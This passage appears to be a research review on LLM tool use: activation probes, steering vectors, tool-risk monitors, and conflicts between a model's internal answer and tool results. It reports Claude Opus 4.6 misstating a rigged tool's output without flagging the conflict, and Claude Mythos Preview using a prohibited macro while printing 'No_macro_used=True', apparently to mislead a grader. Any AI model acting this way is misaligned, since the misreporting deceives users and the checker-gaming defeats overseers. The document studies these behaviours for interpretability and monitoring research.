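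Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Qwen models, the directions for needing a tool and calling one were partly aligned in some intermediate layers on arithmetic. They were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model computes its first output token. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the final layer. Cheng, Fan and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which a network represents the need for a tool but doesn't call it.

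The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence for such a gap than it looks. Two probes with orthogonal weights can still give correlated outputs if the activations along both directions vary together. The probes were also trained on two sets of labels that barely agree, so one would expect different directions, and the low similarity partly reflects that mismatch in behaviour.

Tracing individual questions provides a second argument for the gap. Cheng, Fan and colleagues treated the need probe's output at the last layer as the model's "cognition" and asked where each mismatch arose. In most cases the probe was right and the model's decision whether to call the tool was wrong, often even when the probe was confident. But a probe trained on the true labels finds whatever in the activations best predicts the need, whether or not the network uses it. In arithmetic, the length of the expression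 alone is a good predictor.

Their test on held-out questions is more informative. They forced a call whenever the probe predicted a need and blocked it otherwise, so any remaining mismatch was due to the probe's errors. The last column uses the share of questions in the full dataset that needed a tool to show what would have happened if they had ignored the activations and blocked every call.

| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Following the probe | Blocking every call |
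|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | about 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | about 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | about 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | about 28% |

Most of the largest improvement, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, could be achieved without a probe, because that model rarely needed the calculator. The Llama result on arithmetic is much better evidence that the activations carry information about whether the model needs the tool. On TruthfulQA the probe still helps, but its errors make up a large part of the original mismatch, so it's harder to attribute the mismatch to the model failing to act on what it knows.

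Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for the probe. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues asked each model for a "yes" or "no" answer, agreement between the answers and the actual need was between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about whether to call a tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

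They also steered the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along the call direction, which corrected between 94.5 and 100% of the mismatched decisions on arithmetic and between 66.2 and 99.1% on TruthfulQA. This direction therefore affects the decision. They did not steer along the need direction, arguing that no output shows the model's internal estimate of need. That seems too pessimistic, because a researcher could add the need direction and count the calls. A higher rate would show that the network can use this signal. They acknowledge that their current evidence about need is correlational.

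### How the definition of need changes the result

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their probes predicted whether a model needed a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. The tasks covered 15 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, factual questions and tracing code.

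Sun and colleagues had the model answer each task once without a tool, and labelled the task as needing one if the answer was wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues labelled a tool unnecessary only if the model answered correctly in all ten attempts. If a model gets a problem right 80% of the time, the chance that the tool is labelled unnecessary is 80% with one attempt and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, with ten. The two studies would usually give this problem opposite labels. A single attempt makes the labels noisier for problems of middling difficulty, while ten attempts put nearly all such problems in the "necessary" class. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues varied the number of attempts, the share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% with five attempts to 34.7% with fifteen, averaged over the four models.

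The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Sun and colleagues built every kind of problem in three levels of difficulty. The easy ones include the capital of France and the mean of three small numbers. The hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented people and events, which no model could have learned about. It's easy to tell many of the easy problems from the hard ones by their text alone. Within a single level, the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96, so the probes did more than recognise the level. But each level contains all 15 kinds of problem, and a probe could learn which kinds a model tends to fail.

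The two studies also report scores on different scales, which makes an AUROC of 0.9 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.4 look far apart. The results look similar when compared by accuracy. Sun and colleagues' probes were right on 85 to 89% of tasks, and Cheng, Fan and colleagues' probes were right on 80 to 91% in the held-out test.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) defined when a tool is needed without reference to the model being studied. They took recorded multi-step tasks from an Nvidia dataset and counted a tool as needed if the next recorded step was a tool call. Their probes used sparse autoencoder features from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B to predict this label, with accuracies of 75.3% and 71.4% respectively, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because both models had the same labels, these scores don't show whether the activations reflect what each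 model can do without a tool.

Tatsat and Shater chose sparse features so that an auditor could see what had triggered a warning, although probes on the raw activations were more accurate. The descriptions of the top features include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe what a text is about and not whether a model needs help with it. To test the features' importance, they set some to zero in the probe's input, but not in the network. Removing ten features this way changed four in ten predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only one in ten for Gemma. This is evidence about the probe and doesn't show whether the features affect tool calls.

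The monitor could still be useful. On recorded tasks, GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these cases before the model acted. Without retraining, the probe also agreed with the correct label on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. Gemma itself called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that didn't need one.

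Sun and colleagues used their probe to change the model's behaviour. Depending on the probe's prediction, they began the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The probe's prediction is therefore useful to a developer, but because it reaches the model as words in its context, the result doesn't show that the network uses the same information to determine whether to call a tool when no such sentence is added.

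They also found an extreme case in which a probe could detect from the activations that a tool was needed, but the model failed to call one. When they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The probe's AUROC was still above 0.9.

### What sets off a call

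If the need for a tool only weakly influences whether a model calls one, other factors must explain the calls. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues found that the wording of the request and the format of the prompt can have a very strong influence. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. In this mode, the first token of the response shows whether the model has decided to call a tool, because it opens every tool call with the same special token.

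They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one verb, such as one asking the model to "write" a function and the other to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs in which the first prompt led to a tool call and the second to ordinary text, and used 300 to study the mechanism and 200 for testing. They then used activation patching to look for where the difference took effect. Copying the layer 24 activations at the last prompt token from the "write" run into the "discuss" run produced a tool call every time.

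The average difference at this position over the 300 pairs is their tool-call vector. With h for the activations there, and xᵢ and xᵢ′ for the two prompts in pair i, it is

μ = (1/300) Σ [ h(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ′) ]

Adding μ to the activations of the "discuss" prompts in the test set made the model call a tool in every case, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call. The vector also worked on a much less artificial benchmark of multi-turn customer service, with thousands of tokens of context and at least 16 tools. Adding it there turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

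Gong and colleagues found that most of the difference between requests to "write" and requests to "discuss" came from "discuss" suppressing an existing tendency to call a tool. They had expected "write" to produce a signal that favours tools. They traced the tendency to the standard text around a user's request in a tool-using system, which contains role instructions, descriptions of the tools and a template for formatting a call. With all three parts present, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for a request to discuss. With the template alone, it was above 0.99 for both. Without the template, it was less than one in a million.

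To see how the suppression works, Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a block of the network computes. Features that were more active for "discuss" contributed about twice as much to the tool-call vector as features that were more active for "write". When they switched off the five features with the largest suppressing effect, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts instead of none. These features therefore account for some of the suppression, but most of it must come from elsewhere. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families and had up to 24 billion parameters. The vector transferred less well in some of them. In Granite-3.3-8B, for example, it stopped only 35.5% of calls on requests that implied a task without an explicit instruction.

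This may explain the mismatches. Neither a formatting template nor the verb in a request depends on whether the model can do the task unaided. If similar cues drive calls on ordinary questions, a model could easily use a calculator for a simple sum in one setting and skip it for a long one in another. Sun and colleagues found that models call tools too often by default, including Llama-3.3-70B with 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B usually did without the calculator in the ten-run study. Such cues might also explain this difference, because the two studies presented their tools in different ways.

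The explanation is untested. Gong and colleagues labelled one group of suppressing features "non-necessity", based on the text that activates them, but didn't check whether these features also respond to problems that the model can solve reliably by itself. This check would be fairly easy because their study and the one that measured need by ten attempts both included Qwen3-8B.

### Which tool to call

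When a model has several tools, it normally has to write the name of one of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, read this choice just before the model writes the name. They took two or three example requests for each tool and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. The average is the tool vector. With h(x) for the activations on request x, the vector of tool i is

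vᵢ = (1/n) Σ h(x), summed over the n example requests for tool i

To read a new request, they compare its activations with every tool vector and pick the one with the highest cosine similarity. To steer from tool a to tool b, they add the difference between two vectors at the same token:

h ← h + α (v_b − v_a)

The factor α sets the strength of the edit and was 0.7 in the main experiment. The model then writes the rest of the call as usual.

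Being able to read the correct tool from a model's activations is little evidence of how the model chooses a tool. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the tool vectors identified the correct tool for 53 to 82% of requests, depending on the model. A small sentence encoder given only the request identified it for 81%. The tool vectors even worked on models that could hardly call tools. Before Gemma 3 4B was trained to follow instructions, it wrote the correct tool's name for 3% of requests, while the tool vectors identified the correct tool from its activations for 75%. Any competent network's activations will reflect that a question is about the weather, whether or not the network is about to call a weather tool.

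Steering can provide further evidence because it edits the activations while the request stays the same. If the edit changes the tool call, the edited direction must have some influence on the choice. Wu and colleagues tested all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools, on requests they had not used to build the steering vectors. Steering produced the full name of the target tool in 56 to 78% of pairs, across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

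These rates partly reflect how the tools are named. The main experiment edited the last layer, where an edit can change only the first token of the name. Four of the 15 tools have names beginning with "get", such as `get_weather` and `get_news`. If steering makes the model write "get", the model completes the name based on the unedited prompt. Steering could therefore switch at most 165 of the 210 pairs, and the models switched tools in 72 to 99% of those.

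Steering at the last layer might simply raise the score of the first token of the target tool's name, which wouldn't explain how the network chooses a tool. Wu and colleagues built a direction that only raises this score and compared it with the tool vectors at every depth in three models. The score-raising direction did at least as well at the last layer, but the tool vectors switched more calls in the middle layers. The researchers also removed the part of the tool vectors that aligned with the tool names. At the middle layers where the two directions differed most, 92 to 100% of the switches survived, but at the last layer at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched.

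An edit in the middle layers therefore affects the choice of tool before the network turns it into a name. The edit's success doesn't prove that the network normally chooses this way, since a large enough edit might work through a mechanism that ordinary requests never use. Activation patching helps because it starts from differences that occur naturally. Wu and colleagues took pairs of requests for different tools and copied from one to the other only the part of the difference in activations that lay along the steering direction. At layers where copying the whole difference had a clear effect, copying this part recovered 30 to 84% of that effect. The steering direction therefore carries a substantial part of the choice, and other directions carry the rest.

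Similar tools are harder to separate. Steering never switched between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are nearly parallel. But these two names also start with the same word, which alone could make an edit at the last layer fail, so the example doesn't show how much of the failure is due to meaning. Wu and colleagues got clearer results with 15 real programming interfaces from five domains, such as finance. Steering nearly always produced an interface from the right domain, but it produced the right interface in only 23 to 37% of pairs. In the three models they checked, a direction built from the averages of whole domains produced exactly the same successes and failures, so on this list the vectors carried nothing more specific than the domain.

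The model is also more likely to choose the wrong tool when the request is about equally close to two tool vectors. This signal predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, and it did better than the model's confidence in its first token on three of them. But the model's confidence in the tools' full names, which requires no access to activations, did about as well. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, too few to tell which signal is better.

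Tatsat and Shater trained a second probe to predict the risk of the next tool call. They labelled calls that only look something up as low risk, calls that create or write something as medium risk, and calls that log in, send messages outside the system or execute something dangerous as high risk. The probe was right for 90.3% of calls with GPT-OSS and 88.5% with Gemma, but labelling every call low risk would have been nearly as accurate, because low-risk calls made up 89% of the GPT-OSS data and 87% of the Gemma data. The probe still found roughly 70% of the high-risk calls in both models and about half of the medium-risk ones.

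The risk labels came from lists of keywords, and several of the probe's top features respond to passwords and logins. The probe may therefore detect vocabulary instead of consequences. A program that deletes files can be dangerous without mentioning accounts, and the danger may depend on which files exist when it runs.

### What to put in the call

After a successful switch, some models adapted the arguments to the new tool. For example, Gemma 3 4B normally answers a question about the weather in Tokyo by sending "Tokyo" to a weather tool. When Wu and colleagues steered it to a search tool, it sent "weather in Tokyo". When they steered it from a translation tool to a music player, it responded to "Translate hello to French" by requesting a song called "hello". Similar changes occurred when they just supplied the new tool's name as text, so the name alone may explain them.

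The attempts to control the value of an argument failed. One likely reason is that the model chooses the tool's name at a single known position but writes the argument later and can copy it from the question. To change 222 into 223 in the call `pow(7, 222, 1000)`, an edit made before the call would have to outweigh the 222 in the user's question when the model writes the argument several tokens later. An edit at the last layer of an earlier token could do this only by changing the text that the model writes in between.

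Researchers have had more success in detecting wrong arguments than in changing them. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of the finished call. The tool has not yet run at this point, so a monitor could still stop the call. They evaluated 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and excluded the least accurate models from the probing. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.8 in most layers. Scores were about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion.

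The most useful errors to catch are wrong values of the right type, because ordinary software can already reject a call with broken syntax or a missing argument. Wrong values were among the most common errors in the models that Yeats and colleagues probed, occurring in roughly 3 to 9% of calls. The probes' reported scores combine several kinds of error, so it isn't clear how well they detect wrong values alone.

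Yeats and colleagues tested whether the probes detect errors in general by training them on some kinds of error and testing them on others. For instance, they trained on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax, and tested on invented tools, unnecessary calls and arguments of the wrong type. The probes still had an AUROC above 0.75 for many models, and the results were again better for the larger ones. The researchers conclude that the probes pick up a general representation of correctness.

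The mix of programming languages in the test suggests a simpler explanation for some of this. Qwen3-8B was right on about 96% of the Python requests but only about 61% of those for Java and JavaScript, and 59 of its 84 errors came from the 150 requests in those two languages. A classifier that flagged every Java and JavaScript request would catch 70% of the errors and wrongly flag 14% of the correct calls, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC would be 0.77. Such a classifier could also transfer from one kind of error to another if both are concentrated in the same languages. The probes did better than this baseline in many cases, but much of their score may come from detecting which requests are hard. Testing them within a single language would show whether it does.

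A monitor based on these probes would raise many false alarms. When Yeats and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls in the late layers of the largest models, and 50 to 60% in the smaller ones. If one of the largest models made 1,000 calls and 100 were wrong, the monitor would catch 90 of the wrong calls but also flag around 306 correct ones, so fewer than one in four alarms would point to a wrong call. That could be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second check that takes little compute, but not if a person has to review each one.

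### Whether the program will return the right answer

None of these probes predicts whether a program will return the right answer. Yeats and colleagues labelled calls by checking the tool's name and arguments, which works well for a short call with a fixed list of parameters. A program that a model writes can fail in ways that this check doesn't cover. The program for Lin and Xu's polygon problem had to loop over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. With `range(1, 100)`, which stops at 99 in Python, it would have run without an error and returned 930 instead of 940.

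The activations might contain signs of such a mistake. Lin and Xu's argument about random oracles limits what a network can anticipate about a tool's output, but not its ability to recognise a correct program. A network could reliably distinguish a correct program for computing a SHA-256 hash from a faulty one without containing any digit of the hash. Testing this would require probes trained on longer programs, with labels that come from running the code and checking the answer. Those probes could still assess only the program as the model wrote it. A correct program can return a wrong answer if it reads an outdated file or calls a library function that contains a bug, and the network has no information about either problem unless something in its context or training mentions it.

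## What does the network do with the result it gets back?

A tool result enters the context as ordinary tokens. The network can copy it, weigh it against an answer it computed internally, or ignore it. Weighing here means only that both the result and the internal answer affect which token comes next, with or without a deliberate comparison.

The final text often fits all three possibilities. If a network has already worked out that 7 to the power 222 ends in 049, the model writes 049 whether or not it uses the interpreter's "49". Agreement with the tool can therefore be misleading. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, questions it could already answer and a tool it was free to call. Its answers matched the tool's value 88.5% of the time, but it ran the tool in only 38.5% of cases.

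A disagreement between the tool and the network is more informative, but it still leaves some doubt. Suppose the tool returns 492, the network has computed 491, and the model writes 491. The network may have ignored the result, or the result may have had some influence and lost. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores:

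P(491) / P(492) = exp(s₄₉₁ − s₄₉₂)

In a simplified example, each number is one token and both start with the same score. If the internal answer adds 5 to the score of 491 and the tool result adds 3 to the score of 492, the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, in favour of 491. If the tool result adds nothing, the odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. In both cases, a single response will most likely contain 491. These scores are invented, but Anthropic has studied a real conflict between the same two numbers.

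### A rigged tool and a correct answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in automated audits before the model's release, the model sometimes told the user that a tool had returned the expected result when it had returned a wrong or surprising one. In the example that Anthropic analysed, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's output and didn't mention the conflict.

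Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss the same transcript in their work on natural language autoencoders. They add that it had an unusual system prompt, the text a developer uses to instruct a model before the user's first message. They don't disclose the wording, but the prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons and told the model to report results accurately. The model's answer was arithmetically correct but misreported what the tool had returned, and the user had no way to notice. Telling the model that outputs were hidden may have made a false report more likely. Neither account gives a rate, so it's unclear how often the model would do this under an ordinary prompt.

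Features related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose. An attribution graph for the reported number suggested a more benign explanation. The graph had two competing paths, one from a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool result and another from a feature for numbers ending in 91 at the user's question. The network had computed 491 while processing the question, before the model called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, attention brought in information from both places. By this account, the network used the tool result, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

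The case also shows Opus 4.6 computing an answer inside the network even though the user had asked it to leave the calculation to a tool. The example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 couldn't show this, because Haiku had to write the sum next.

The graph is only an estimate, so a more direct test would be to switch off the features for numbers ending in 91 and check whether the model then reports 492. Neither account describes such a test. The graph also explains only which number Opus 4.6 chose, not why it left out the conflict. The model could have written that the tool returned 492 but that the answer should be 491.

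The network's internals can't show why the tool returned 492, because the network would have received the same characters if the interpreter had a bug or an attacker had tampered with it. The graph doesn't show which number is right either. If the network had been wrong and the tool right, the graph could have looked similar, with the network's wrong answer overriding the tool's correct one. Anthropic knew that 491 was right because it had designed the test.

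Strong internal answers can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another failure of Opus 4.6, in which the model kept giving an answer such as 48 even though its written calculations kept producing the correct answer, 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers from its training data. No tool was involved, but a similar conflict with a calculator could lead a model to override a correct result.

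### Signs of deception after the false report

Anthropic found that the features related to deception and mistakes were active on tokens after the model had written 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used text descriptions of the activations, found references to deception at the false answer itself but not on the tokens before it. The network selects a token in one forward pass and takes it as input in the next, so the activations at the false answer also come after the choice of number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

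Anthropic offers two further pieces of evidence that the model recognised its report as false. The first comes from an activation oracle, a version of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to describe activations in words. One of its descriptions of the activations at the token after 491 was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." For the second, Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, and the continuations included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

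The oracle adds less evidence than it seems to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did their case study during the same audit, and their autoencoder appears to be the same tool or a later version of it, so its descriptions aren't independent confirmation. The simulated user's doubts would be more convincing if they were compared with transcripts in which the model had reported the tool's output correctly, because a model may often write a sceptical user after a bare number.

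The sparse autoencoder features come from a different method, so they are more independent evidence. However, a feature for deception can respond to deception as a subject, including a lie told by a character in a story. This could be checked by giving the model a transcript with the false report written in by hand. If the same features became active, they would reflect the presence of a false statement in the text, regardless of who wrote it.

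Even if the benign reading is right, Anthropic thinks a model that represents its own reports as deceptive might start to misbehave more broadly. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can have this effect. Anthropic has no evidence that this happened with Opus 4.6.

### How reliable are the descriptions?

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders can contain made-up details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for themes, giving more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens, and checking claims about the text against the text itself. For example, one of the oracle's descriptions included the phrase "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". The theme fits the situation, but the specific claim is at best ambiguous, because 491 was the right answer to the problem and was wrong only as a report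 of the tool's output.

To measure how often such claims are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the text. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the autoencoder rebuilt the activation. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

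All of these tests concern what the text contains. The important claims in the 491 case are about what the network was doing, such as returning to a stored answer or registering a discrepancy, and nobody can check those against the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model that writes the descriptions could draw inferences beyond what the activation contains. For instance, an activation might encode only that the tool returned 492 and the assistant wrote 491. The model describing it could call this deceptive even if the original network had not represented it as deceptive.

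The training method makes this a realistic concern. Before the reinforcement learning described earlier, the description-writing model was trained on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text and was told to identify what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Training began, then, with plausible guesses about another model's processing. The later reward for rebuilding activations should favour descriptions that match the activations, but it doesn't directly reward true claims.

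A missing theme is also hard to interpret. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of this suspicion. The absence of references to deception before 491 is therefore limited evidence that the network wasn't planning a false report. It is still some evidence, because the method has detected such reasoning elsewhere. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and put `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model wrote nothing about a grader.

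The finding that the network had computed 491 in advance is better supported than any conclusion about deception, because it recurs in the descriptions and a different method, the attribution graph, also supports it. Checking every token with these descriptions would take a lot of compute in ordinary tool use. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

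### How often do answers and tools conflict?

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured conflicts that arise without a rigged tool. They asked seven models the same questions twice, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. The questions came from five standard benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. With f for the model, q for the question and T for the tools, they define a conflict as

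f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

The table gives the share of all questions in each category.

| Model | Answers conflict | Only the tool-based answer is right | Only the memory-based answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
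| Watt-8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3-8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

Tool-based answers were better for the three models with the fewest conflicts, and memory-based answers were better for the other four. Those four probably didn't have worse tools. A tool-based answer also depends on the model choosing a tool, writing a sensible request and interpreting the output, so many of these conflicts may be due more to the request than to the tool. The average conflict rate across the seven models is 39.9%, although Cheng, Pan and Amiri report 49.8%.

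They also showed each model its two answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. They report that GPT-4o had a "tool bias" of 41.7% and a "memory bias" of 41.9%, but it isn't clear what these numbers measure. As printed, the formula for memory bias gives the probability that the memory-based answer is wrong, given that it is wrong and the tool-based answer is right, which is always 1. The formula for tool bias has the same flaw. In discussing the results, they treat both figures as shares of all responses.

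Changing the prompt did little to reduce conflicts. With a warning about misinformation, GPT-4o's conflict rate fell from 14.1% to 13.8% and QwQ-32B's from 75.4% to 71.7%. Giving the models additional retrieved information lowered the rates more, to 11.5% and 55.7%.

### Following a wrong tool

MemToC is better suited to testing whether models follow a wrong tool result, because Varlamov and colleagues controlled what the tool returned. They selected 542 factual questions from an existing set of tool-use problems and prepared a correct tool result and a plausible wrong one for each. They first asked each model for its best guess without a tool, then repeated the question with one of the prepared results. They therefore knew whether the model's own answer was right, whether the tool's was right, and which of the two the model finally gave.

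One question was who played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without a tool, a model correctly answered Harry Morgan. The rigged tool then returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, and the model changed its answer to Stevenson.

Varlamov and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models this way, with three versions of the instructions. They added a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B as the only larger model for comparison.

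| Model | Keeps its own correct answer when the tool is wrong | Follows a correct tool when its own answer is wrong | Repeats the tool's answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 96% | 85% |

The models accepted wrong tool results almost as readily as correct ones. Even the 70-billion-parameter model abandoned its own correct answer in about four out of five cases where the tool contradicted it.

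This is the opposite of what Opus 4.6 did with 492, but the cases differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one difference. Opus 4.6 is a much more capable model, and it could work out its arithmetic problem from the question. The small models had trivia questions and had to guess even when unsure, so they may have had little confidence in some of their correct answers. Anthropic's example also came from an audit for unusual behaviour, so it may not be typical even of Opus 4.6.

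In both cases, however, the user gets no warning of the conflict. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had repeated a tool's wrong answer, and none of the responses mentioned that the model's own knowledge disagreed. The true rate of such acknowledgments could still be as high as 3%. An earlier version of the benchmark produced 11 acknowledgments in 118 responses, but Varlamov and colleagues have since changed both the questions and the rules for counting. When annotators judged how an assistant should handle such conflicts, they generally preferred that it point out the disagreement.

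A tool can also suppress the model's own answer without supplying another. When the tool returned a service-unavailable error, Llama-3.1-8B repeated its correct answer for only 9% of the questions it had just answered correctly, compared with 35% when the error was a denied permission. Most of the other responses to such errors were refusals.

Conversely, the model sometimes gave a correct answer only after it saw a wrong result. In a pilot test that allowed "UNKNOWN" as a reply, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 104 of 107 questions but got some of them right after seeing a wrong tool result. A model's answers without tools are therefore an imperfect test of what its network can recall.

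The exact rates depend heavily on the test's design. Llama-3.3-70B kept its correct answer in 83.7% of conflicts in an earlier version of MemToC and in 21.3% in the final version. Between versions, Varlamov and colleagues replaced implausible wrong values with more believable ones and changed how they selected questions. Rewording the instructions alone changed the small models' rates by 7 to 15 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B ranked highest of the four with one wording and lowest with another.

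For 443 questions, the researchers also tested a wrong value that was further from the truth, such as a person from another century. None of the four small instruction-tuned models became significantly better at keeping its own correct answer. When the models had no correct answer of their own, they repeated the more distant value less often, so the plausibility of a result does have some effect.

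### Labels, instructions and training

Cheng, Pan and Amiri argue that tool results differ from retrieved documents because they bypass attention unless the system explicitly puts them back into the prompt. The software usually does put them back, so tool results and documents reach the network by the same route. The label on a result can still affect whether the network uses it. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong values as snippets from a document search instead of tool results, Qwen2.5-7B repeated them 35 percentage points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other models showed no clear change. Llama-3.1-8B also used correct values 12 points less often, which suggests that the search label made it less likely to use any value and didn't make it better at spotting errors.

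Instructions had a similar side effect. The researchers tested three sentences, adding one at a time to the prompt. In the first, they warned the model that tool outputs may be wrong. In the second, they told it to trust its own knowledge when confident. In the third, they asked it to state any conflict and answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right. In this table, the first number in each cell is how often the model kept its own correct answer when the tool was wrong. The second is how often it followed a correct tool when its own answer was wrong. All figures are for one wording of the main instructions.

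| Model | No added sentence | Warning | Trust own knowledge if confident | State the conflict or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% / 87.8% | 21.0% / 75.1% | 50.6% / 79.4% | 12.3% / 23.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8% / 80.2% | 17.7% / 80.2% | 25.0% / 82.6% | 21.0% / 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9% / 82.6% | 40.3% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 75.1% | 1.5% / 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% / 88.2% | 8.7% / 88.2% | 18.9% / 85.8% | 43.3% / 35.3% |

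Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B largely behaved as if they had simply become more suspicious of tools, keeping more of their own correct answers but also rejecting more correct results. Gemma 2 9B did better. When told to trust its own knowledge, it kept more correct answers without rejecting more correct results. The warning also made all four models less likely to admit that they had no answer when the tool failed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 89.3% to 16.4%.

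Fine-tuning the models on examples of both correct and wrong tool results also had mixed outcomes. With ordinary supervised training, Gemma 2 9B kept its correct answer 17 percentage points more often and also followed correct tools more often. Mistral-7B kept its correct answer 42 points more often but followed correct tools 28 points less often. Both models were trained with the same method, so the difference must lie in the models themselves or in how they respond to training, and we can't identify it from their answers alone.

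### Is the internal answer still there?

When a model gives up its correct answer after seeing a tool result, the result may have replaced that answer in the network, or the answer may still be there but represented less strongly than the result. Varlamov and colleagues looked for the answer with a Jacobian lens, a method that uses the estimated effect of an activation on the output to rank every token in the vocabulary. They applied the lens at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its response, and recorded the best rank that the model's own answer to each question reached across a range of layers.

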